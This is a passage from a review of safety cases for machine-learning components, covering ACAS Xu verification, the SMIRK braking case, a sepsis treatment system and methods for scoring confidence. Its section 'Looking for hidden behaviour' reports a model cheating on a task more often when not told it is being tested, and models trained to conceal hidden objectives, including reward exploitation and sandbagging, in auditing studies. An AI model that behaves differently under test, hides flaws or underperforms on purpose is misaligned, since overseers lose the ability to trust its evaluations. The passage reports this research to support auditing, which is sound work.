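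Each network takes in the distance and angle to the other aircraft, called the intruder, along with the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options for advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system chooses which network to use based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

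Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks (*Reluplex*, 2017). Each network contains 300 units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Fixing which units give zero turns the network into a set of linear equations, and a solver can then easily check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex leaves most units undecided and considers both cases for a unit only when that unit repeatedly blocks a solution. If no case contains an input that breaks the property, the property holds for every input in the chosen range.

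The results were mixed, but most of the ten properties held where Reluplex reached an answer:

- On 42 networks, Reluplex proved two properties saying that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead.
- It proved a limit on one of the scores for 41 networks, after about four and a half days of computing, but ran out of time on another four.
- It found violations of a related property in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.
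- It found one input where a network gave different advice from the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

The proofs could also be wrong, because Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates. It checks for accumulated errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee a correct result.

A larger problem is that these properties concern a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advice and on how the aircraft moves in response. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that an early version of the complete system was safe. They simplified the task as far as they reasonably could by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They counted any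 approach within 500 feet at the same altitude as a collision.

Their method starts from collisions and works backwards. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and last advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks on those positions to see whether the advice would have led to that collision. They repeated this until they ran out of earlier positions or reached positions where the aircraft were too far apart for the system to be active. They rounded positions to a grid to keep their number finite. They then replayed each apparent collision on the original networks without rounding.

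This usually produced a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, a slow aircraft was told to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, about 10 nautical miles away, but still couldn't get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system told it to turn back into danger, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

Random testing would have had trouble finding many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the same number that earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per batch. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. A batch with no collisions would justify the true claim that fewer than two in a million such encounters end in collision,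 but it would not reveal the collision Bak and Tran found at 964 feet per second. In the simulated collisions of this type, no aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second.

The developers could have used their process records to decide what needed proof. Bak and Tran took their ranges of speed and distance from those used in training. They also traced one collision to a likely cause in how the networks receive angles. As the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, the number for its direction jumped from −π to π, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A reviewer who knew about this encoding could have asked for tests around that jump.

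Bak and Tran proved safety for a version of the networks that rounds its inputs, but not for the original networks, and only when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They suggest using the rounded version itself, because it behaves like a large table that engineers can check completely. Their experiments tested an early prototype, so they don't show that any aircraft now in service has these faults.

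### Looking for hidden behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-deployment tests, reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in use. Test awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

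One small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told in the first line of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

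Researchers have used "auditing games" to study whether investigators can find behaviour that a model conceals. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to a model's weights and training data. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring used in its training, and further training had taught it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

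The investigators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability, without any information about the training data or methods. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, interacting with the models without access to their internals was not enough. But the two games involved different models, flaws and investigators, so comparing them can't show how much access to the training data helps. A better experiment would give the same model to many teams, since four are too few, and provide the training data to a randomly chosen half.

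AuditBench has far more trials. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

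The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a version of the model altered to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many responses whose opening words the tool chose | 51.6% |
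| Conversation, plus many messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a separate language model to prepare a wide range of prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. Tools that inspected or altered the model's internals helped on some models and made the auditor slightly less successful on others. For example, the version meant to be more honest often reported faults it didn't have, which misled the auditor.

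No auditor in AuditBench received the training data, so the benchmark compares different ways of examining the product. But some of the best tools seem to have worked by recovering information about training. When a model that favoured Anthropic's researchers wrote messages in the user's role, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it. Someone with the training conversations could probably have found the same clue by reading them.

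The training method also affects how much an unsuccessful audit should lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an auditor then finds none. If auditors never raise false alarms, the chance falls to about 5% for a model like those in the easiest group and to about 8% for one like those in the hardest. An assessor who doesn't know how developers trained the model can't tell which figure is more accurate for it.

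These percentages don't apply directly to real audits. Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw and the auditor could guess ten times, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none. Most of the results also come from one underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a more capable auditor might do better. Most importantly, the researchers planted the flaws through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find, and the training data might not contain a document that describes it.

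## Published safety cases for learned components

Complete safety cases for learned components are rarely public. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) surveys 224 studies of safety cases and gives two reasons: a safety case can reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers, and writing one takes a lot of work. The safety case for one air traffic control system is more than 500 pages long and refers to about 400 other documents.

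Three published examples follow AMLAS in whole or in part. Their components detect pedestrians, guide a model car through a junction and recommend drug doses. These are case reports, so they can't show that writing a safety case makes a system safer. The researchers chose the systems themselves, and two of the three teams had also built the system they assessed. None of the systems was in ordinary service, so there are no accident or patient records to compare with the safety claims.

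### SMIRK: a complete case in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets out the whole safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish companies and researchers developed the system during a two-year project and published the safety case, the software and the data. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The operational design domain is deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

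SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it detects one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a second network, the out-of-distribution safeguard, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses that part to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, SMIRK doesn't brake. Otherwise, it checks the detection against simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians in mid-air, and brakes as hard as it can if the detection passes.

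The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something else, which the team calls "ghost braking". The safeguard addresses ghost braking. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can do nothing about ghost braking.

The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the operational design domain. Process evidence supports the claims about the requirements, data and training. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and logs record how the team generated the data and trained the network. Tests of the component on the verification data and tests of the whole braking system provide product evidence for the claims about performance. Engineers from Infotiv, one of the partner companies, led the verification and had no part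 in developing the network.

One weakness is the source of the requirement that the component detect pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. The team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. A feasibility analysis can show that a network is able to reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough.

### Eight simulated pedestrians

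The simulator had eight suitable human figures. The team ran each one through the same 616 scenarios, which varied its speed, direction and position, giving 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios used simple shapes that should not make the car brake. The team then divided the figures and shapes among the three AMLAS datasets.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
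| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The network had therefore not been trained on any of the people in the verification data, but those people followed the same routes as the people in the training images, in the same kind of landscape and weather. The verification test shows how well the network performs on new people, not on new places or movements.

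The split also weakens the claim that the data are balanced. Borg and colleagues support this claim with figures for the whole collection, which is 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. They chose these proportions to resemble pedestrian deaths on Swedish roads, with extra women to reduce possible gender bias. But the development data, which shaped the network, contain two men, one woman and no children.

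### Test results and the construction worker

The testers counted a detection as correct if the network's box and the correct box overlapped by at least half of the total area they covered. These are the main results on the verification data:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
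| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates in the first row are lower than the miss rates suggest because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detection rate was 99.9% for the network alone and 98.0% with the safeguard.

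Infotiv concluded from its verification that the component met every requirement. But the fourth requirement, as written, is that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may have more than one. The testers allowed 3%. With the safeguard on, the component passes their test but does not meet the written requirement.

The network alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the safeguard. Within 80 metres, the safeguard cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. About half of the original 330 were pyramids. The rest were mostly children whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been correct. The safeguard therefore prevented roughly 165 real mistakes and caused 2,762 new ones, though the verification data contain far more pedestrians than shapes.

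The published counts also give miss rates for particular groups at all distances:

| Pedestrian | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone partly outside the picture | 16% | 22% |

Borg and colleagues looked closely at how well the component detected children, whom they considered the most difficult group. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where a child fills only a few pixels and the requirements no longer apply. Within 80 metres, the component missed 0.6% of children.

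The result for the construction worker is more worrying. All 2,762 of the safeguard's new misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of him. The three figures followed the same routes, so each appears in about 29,000 images within that distance. The component therefore missed the construction worker in about 9% of these images, although the limit is 7%. This is not visible in the average for all three figures, which is 3.2%. In its log of erroneous behaviour, the team mentions children and partly hidden pedestrians but not him. The safeguard may have missed him more often because he wore work clothes, while the three people in its training data wore ordinary clothes.

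A single wrong rejection can also have lasting effects, because SMIRK keeps ignoring an object once the safeguard has rejected it. The system tests might have exposed this problem, but only four of their 25 pedestrian scenarios included the construction worker. The team ran each scenario twice, the second time with small random changes, and the car braked for him in all eight runs. A car that failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters would still pass all eight runs almost half the time.

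In the first run of the 25 scenarios, the car braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before hitting one pedestrian, but hit the other at almost its initial speed of 16 metres per second. The component had worked as intended in both cases, so a safety case for the whole car would also need to consider whether braking could prevent such collisions.

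### What the SMIRK team left open

The simulator limits how far these results generalize. Its scenes contain only what someone placed in them, so the network saw few objects that it could mistake for people. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. At close range, the safeguard couldn't reliably distinguish people from cylinders, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They expect the data and deployment stages to need the most changes in a case for a real car.

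The industrial partners were also worried about liability, and the team removed most of the record of which partner did what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their study. The missing record is also process evidence that Habli and Kelly would have wanted, because an assessor can't judge whether people were competent to do a task without knowing who did it.

### A model car at a junction

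Sivakumar, at York University in Toronto, wrote a safety case for a component that other researchers had already finished. The component is a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It controls a Quanser QCar, a small model car, at a four-way junction without traffic lights in an indoor laboratory. Up to three other cars, some cautious and some aggressive, cross at the same time. The safety case's top claim is that the policy satisfies its safety requirements at the junction.

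Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis based on the automotive standard ISO 26262, then used AMLAS stages 1, 2 and 6 to produce ten artefacts and three arguments. The thesis omits stages 3 to 5 because the developers had already finished the data, training and model, but finishing this work is not evidence that they did it well. The thesis also calls stage 5 "model learning", although in AMLAS it is verification. As a result, the case has no separate verification data and no claim that independent people tested the policy.

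Both process and product evidence can be gathered for a component that is already finished. Sivakumar could have asked the developers for their training records and run new tests. Imrie and colleagues later adapted the omitted stages to reinforcement learning.

Most of the product evidence comes from the developers' own demonstrations of four traffic situations, in which all the cars crossed safely. One requirement is that the QCar avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. If the developers ran each situation once, four successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 47%. They would need 74 successful runs in a row to support the 96% figure with the same confidence. Even then, a 4% failure rate could mean one collision in 25 crossings, which may be acceptable for model cars in a laboratory but not for real cars.

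The thesis also uses these demonstrations to support several claims, including that the requirements are valid, that the policy satisfies them, and that it still does so after deployment. The demonstrations are particularly weak evidence that the requirements are valid. If the requirements omitted a hazard, such as a car that stops in the middle of the junction, four demonstrations in which no car stopped there would not reveal the omission.

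Sivakumar considers the omitted stages highly unlikely to have been relevant. The thesis proposes checking the safety case whenever the system changes, but leaves this for later.

### Recommending treatment for sepsis

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton, Burden and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, examined how to build safety into a reinforcement learning system for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The study started with a model of the clinical workflow. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

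Doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore the limits of safe treatment. The team therefore used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, and counted how often doctors had made each one in a large set of intensive-care records.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
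| Low blood pressure | Give no vasopressors and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Give the maximum dose of vasopressors | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | Give no fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Give the maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician recommended three of these decisions significantly less often than the doctors had made them. The difference for the third row, which covered only 661 records, wasn't statistically significant. Because there is no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs.

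The team then tried to make the system safer by changing its training. The original system had learned from rewards based on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. The team added a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision and retrained the system.

Across 984,269 decisions, doctors made 21,489 hazardous ones. The original system recommended 20,079, and the system retrained with a penalty for such decisions recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made. The penalty helped, but the system still made thousands of hazardous recommendations. An assessor who had seen only the training records might have expected much better behaviour, so product evidence was needed to show how much the change in training had achieved.

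A separate rule could block all four decisions, but some may be right for particular patients, such as those who need unusually high blood pressure after bleeding around the brain. Doctors were also more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps on purpose. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the records. Making fewer of these decisions than doctors do is therefore not necessarily safer.

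The test results have a further weakness, because these totals come from the data used to train the system. Festor and colleagues estimated the rewards that each approach would earn, but did not measure what would happen to patients who received the recommended treatment. The median estimated reward was 90 points for the retrained system, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. However, these estimates depend directly on the reward function, which was harsher for the retrained system.

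The study is also not a complete AMLAS case, because it relies on an earlier paper for details of the data and leaves testing in hospitals for later. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use unchanged in practice.

### General-purpose models

A large language model can do many jobs, including some that its developers never planned, whereas the pedestrian detector, the model car and the sepsis system each have one narrow job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on safety cases for such models and finds that existing examples tend to cover isolated topics, such as protection against misuse or keeping a case up to date. A case as complete as SMIRK's is therefore unusual.

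Developers discover many of a general-purpose model's capabilities only after training. Safety cases for these models can therefore include "inability" claims, which say that a model cannot do a particular harmful thing. The evidence comes mainly from tests, so its strength depends on the quality of the testers' attempts to make the model do it. If they try too few approaches, they may wrongly conclude that the model cannot do it.

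Many tasks also have no agreed correct answer. Lee and colleagues say that developers then often argue by comparison, for example that a model is no worse than the people who do the work now. Their case study concerns an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Suppose the system and experienced staff choose the same bid in 90 of 100 past competitions. Their agreement supports the comparison only if the staff generally chose well, because the two would also agree if both tended to prefer longer bids regardless of quality.

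A government department that buys access to a model may also have no training records to inspect, and the provider may update the model without notice. The department could ask for a fixed snapshot or repeat its tests after each update. It could also keep its own process evidence, such as records of which version it tested and how it chose the past competitions.

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, including test results, expert judgement, formal methods, field data and studies of a model's internal mechanisms. None is specifically for training records. A developer that has such records could still use them, as with the AuditBench models, to judge how much weight to give an unsuccessful audit.

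## How assessors turn mixed evidence into a degree of confidence

Suppose the pedestrian detector passed its tests, but its developers kept a poor log of how they trained it. An assessor has to decide how confident to be that the detector is safe enough. Safety engineers have tried writing a second argument about the evidence, searching systematically for objections, and calculating a score.

### A separate argument about confidence

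Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed that engineers write a safety argument, which explains why the system is safe, and a separate confidence argument, which explains why a reader should trust the safety argument's structure and evidence. They thought that mixing the two in safety cases had made the arguments less clear and encouraged unnecessary evidence.

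For the detector, the stopping distance and the miss rate would go in the safety argument, and the access log for the verification data would go in the confidence argument. Assurance claim points, which AMLAS also uses, show where the two arguments connect. Habli and Kelly had already attached process arguments to the test results for the metal press. A confidence argument can also cover the reasoning between claims.

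Some approaches keep process evidence in the main argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for automated vehicles in which the argument about reducing risk has a product branch and a process branch, with confidence arguments attached to it. The process branch covers matters such as safety culture, which can plausibly reduce risk directly, since a company that investigates near misses will probably fix more faults. But some evidence, such as records of how people labelled the images, could reasonably go in either the process branch or a confidence argument. The choice can change a calculated score a lot, even though it matters little to someone reading the case.

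### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to that claim. The search for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024).

They want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. If a step depends on a condition, a "side-claim" states it. For example, an argument that deals with hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. In their view, if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, either the step is fallacious or a claim is missing.

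Evidence supports a safety argument in two steps. It first supports a claim about what was measured, such as "the detector missed 12 pedestrians in 20,000 clips". That claim then supports a more useful one, such as "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 on city streets". To judge the second step, an assessor can compare how likely the measurement would be if the useful claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

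Suppose a safe detector would pass a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely from a safe detector, and it raises a 50% chance that the detector is safe to 95%. But if the developers may have tuned the network on the test clips, an unsafe detector might pass 60% of the time, and a pass would raise the 50% chance only to 61%. The confidence an assessor gains from a pass can therefore depend on whether the access log shows that the developers opened the test clips.

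The developers and assessors then look for defeaters, and they must answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. They stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. In the SMIRK safety case, a useful defeater would have been "the average may hide one person whom the system often misses". To answer it, the team would have had to calculate separate miss rates, which would have exposed the problem with the construction worker.

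If the developers can't answer a defeater, they can make a weaker claim. In an example from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets safety integrity level 3 might, with some further modelling, become 99% confident that it is better than level 2.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that developers counter confirmation bias by looking for ways the system may not be safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people outside the company also challenge the safety case. It suggests ranking defeaters (possible objections to the argument) by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

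Learned components pose a harder problem because Bloomfield and Rushby expect developers to have a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They wrote mainly about conventional systems, such as flight controls. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so an assessor has much less reason to believe that the search for objections has found every important one.

### A score for a cone detector

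A list of answered defeaters doesn't give a degree of confidence, and words such as "likely" can mislead. Different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Numbers can mislead too. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses both examples to argue that numbers can help if people have good grounds for them.

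Subjective logic expresses an opinion about a claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, used it for a neural network that detects traffic cones, so that a car can recognise roadworks. In testing, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. For r successes and s failures, the formulas are:

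belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W sets how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, and is usually 2. The denominator here is 2,334 + 106 + 2 = 2,442, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

The uncertainty is tiny because the test included many cones. It would be just as small if the images were nearly identical or the developers had used them for training. Herd and Heinemann therefore add some uncertainty to allow for what an assessor may not know about the quality of the data. To decide how much to add, an assessor would need records of how people collected and labelled the images, though Herd and Heinemann don't call this process evidence.

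Herd and Heinemann give no rule for choosing the amount. One option is to reduce belief and disbelief by the same proportion and add what was removed to uncertainty. The last column below shows each opinion as a single probability, counting half the uncertainty as belief, which is the usual choice when nothing else is known.

| Reduction for doubts about the data | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Single probability |
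| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| One tenth | 0.860 | 0.039 | 0.101 | 0.91 |
| One half | 0.478 | 0.022 | 0.500 | 0.73 |

All three rows use the same test result, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.73 comes entirely from a judgement about the data. Testing another thousand cones of the same kind would hardly change the difference.

The belief of 0.9558 is almost exactly the share of cones that the network found, whatever the requirement was, so it is also not the probability that the detector is good enough. The formulas would give 0.9558 whether the requirement was to find 90% of cones or 99%, even though these results would make it almost certain that the network met the first requirement and failed the second.

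Herd and Heinemann also update the opinion every ten camera frames while a simulated car drives. A frame violates the safety performance indicator if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without violations raise belief gradually, but a violation moves some belief directly to disbelief, a harsher penalty than in an ordinary Bayesian update. The monitor needs the positions of all the cones. The simulator provides them, but a car on a real road would need another way to detect which cones it had missed.

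### Combining scores up the argument

The cone detector's score supports only one claim. A companion paper, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), gives rules for combining opinions on supporting claims into an opinion on the top claim. The right rule depends on how the supporting claims are related. The examples here apply the rules to the carmaker's car.

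| Relationship | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim is necessary | Conjunction | The detector finds the pedestrian, and the brakes work |
| Any one claim is enough | Disjunction | Either of two separate braking systems can stop the car |
| Independent evidence supports one claim | Cumulative fusion | Two teams test the detector on different streets |
| Overlapping evidence supports one claim | Averaging fusion | Two teams test it on the same clips |

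Assessors also assign each link in the argument an opinion on how well the lower claim supports the one above. Herd and colleagues give every link in their example a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is then only 0.86. With a belief of 0.99 in each link, it would be about 0.97. They give guidance on choosing these figures, including how to convert expert judgements into numbers, but the figures in the example are assumptions.

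The opinions on links are meant to correct a fault in earlier rules. Herd and colleagues object that one earlier method for combining alternative lines of support assumes that dividing a claim into smaller claims adds no uncertainty. That would be wrong if, for example, the developers divided "the car is safe" into claims about five hazards and overlooked a sixth. Another method includes uncertainty about the links but takes more work to use, because it requires separate figures for each supporting claim and for all of them together. Herd and colleagues also argue that existing methods based on subjective logic leave out parts of an argument, including the assumptions attached to claims.

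Their own rules have a serious weakness, which they acknowledge. Conjunction, disjunction and cumulative fusion require independent evidence, but different measurements often come from the same dataset or model. Suppose two teams each analysed the same 2,440 cones and an assessor combined their results by cumulative fusion. The uncertainty would fall by half, from 0.0008 to 0.0004, although nobody had tested another cone. The assessor would need records of where the data came from to notice the mistake.

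Bloomfield and Rushby use ordinary probabilities and have changed their rules for combining them. They used to multiply the confidence in all the supporting claims or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, with only seven components. To reach 95% confidence in that part, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They expected a complete case to be harder still.

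Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these rules for general use, because the result keeps falling as the argument grows. Their new method treats different kinds of support differently:

- If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Doubts of 5% and 10% leave a doubt of 0.5%.
- If the claims cover separate hazards, the assessor takes an average weighted by how much of the risk each hazard represents.
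- If a claim depends on a side-claim, the assessor multiplies the confidence in the two.

Under these rules, the total confidence depends on where a process record sits in the argument. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in the detector from its tests and 80% confidence from a review of its training. If the review is a second, independent reason to believe that the detector is safe, the remaining doubt is 5% of 20%, or 1%, so the total confidence is 99%. If the review instead supports a side-claim that the tests were fair, the total is 95% of 80%, or 76%.

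Either calculation could be right, depending on what the evidence supports. Evidence that the developers never saw the verification data belongs in a side-claim. Evidence that the training images included many wheelchair users might count as a separate reason to trust the detector, but only if the review and the tests are unlikely to be wrong together. If the same team collected both sets of images, the sets could easily have the same gap. When evidence may overlap heavily, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the more conservative rule of using only the higher confidence, here 95%.

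### Counterexamples and a reply

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 scoring methods and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of running controlled experiments or checking the method against past systems. Graydon and Holloway changed some of these examples and got implausible answers.

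One example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers eliminated two hazards. The method converts the argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each claim depends on other claims. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list of hazards was complete.

| Confidence in the hazard list | Original method's confidence in safety | Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation |
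| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

With the original method, confidence in safety fell by less than four percentage points even when the assessor was nearly certain that the list was incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is implausible. Their method multiplies the 90% confidence that the developers dealt with the listed hazards by the confidence in the list. They also say that an assessor would reject the argument in the last row before calculating anything, because Assurance 2.0 first requires the argument to be logically sound.

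They give the same answer to another counterexample, in which averaging hides one very weak claim among 19 strong ones. The answer works if the assessor recognises that the weak claim is false. If the assessor wrongly accepts it, the average could still hide the problem, although Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a low score for one claim can prompt a closer look.

Graydon and Holloway also showed that an average can depend on how someone divides the argument. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If someone replaces the stronger claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each smaller claim would normally have less evidence and therefore lower confidence. A simpler solution is to split the original claim's weight among the ten that replace it, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

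Bloomfield and Rushby defend only their own method. They consider subjective logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because they see it as an attempt to judge all at once whether an argument is sound, whether it survives objections and how strong it is. Their reply answers the particular counterexamples well, but it relies on calculations and reasoning, so it doesn't answer the broader objection that nobody has shown that safety cases with higher scores describe safer systems.

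Assessors can also use the numbers more modestly, to find weak points. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to justify numerical confidence but thought making the estimates could improve a safety case. They also tried using several language models as the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could make the same error each time.

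### Practitioners and decision-makers

Few practitioners use quantitative methods. Herd and colleagues cite a recent study in which the main concerns were the extra effort and poor guidance on how to produce and interpret the figures. The concern about effort is understandable, since every link in their method requires one opinion for when the lower claim is true and another for when it is false.

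A clear score can also hide that the person relying on it doesn't understand the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry about this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), because developers work under time pressure and may use AI to write convincing documents that nobody fully understands. They focus on the people who decide whether to train or deploy a system, but an assessor judging a safety case faces a similar problem.

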